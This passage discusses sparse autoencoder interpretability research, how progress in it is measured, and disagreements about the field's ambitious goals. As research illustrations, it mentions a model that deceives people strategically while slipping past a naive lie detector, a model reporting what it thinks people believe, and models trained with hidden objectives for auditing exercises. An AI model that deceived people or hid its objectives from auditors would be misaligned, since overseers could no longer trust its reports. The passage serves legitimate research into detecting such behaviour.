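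The team most regrets how it measured progress in its SAE research. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations with few active features, but nobody knew how to translate a smaller reconstruction error into a claim about what SAEs could do. The team says it learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

Practical tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team therefore recommends checking repeatedly whether success on the task would still mean progress on the real problem.

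Other researchers defend the original goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including in networks with few non-zero weights, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the researchers who ran the study of 113 datasets, considers it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs if someone has a promising idea, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are great.

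DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work by the same practical results, but does not think it should stop. Marks goes further and suspects that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate explanations should already be useful.

That standard is fair for methods said to be useful today. It is harder to apply to the problems for which people most want complete explanations, because a practical test needs known answers. Marks mentions a model that might tell people either what it believes or what it thinks they believe. If the two match in every available example, a probe trained on those examples can't be relied on to tell them apart. Researchers can test methods on models built with a known hidden objective, as in the auditing exercise, but an objective trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.
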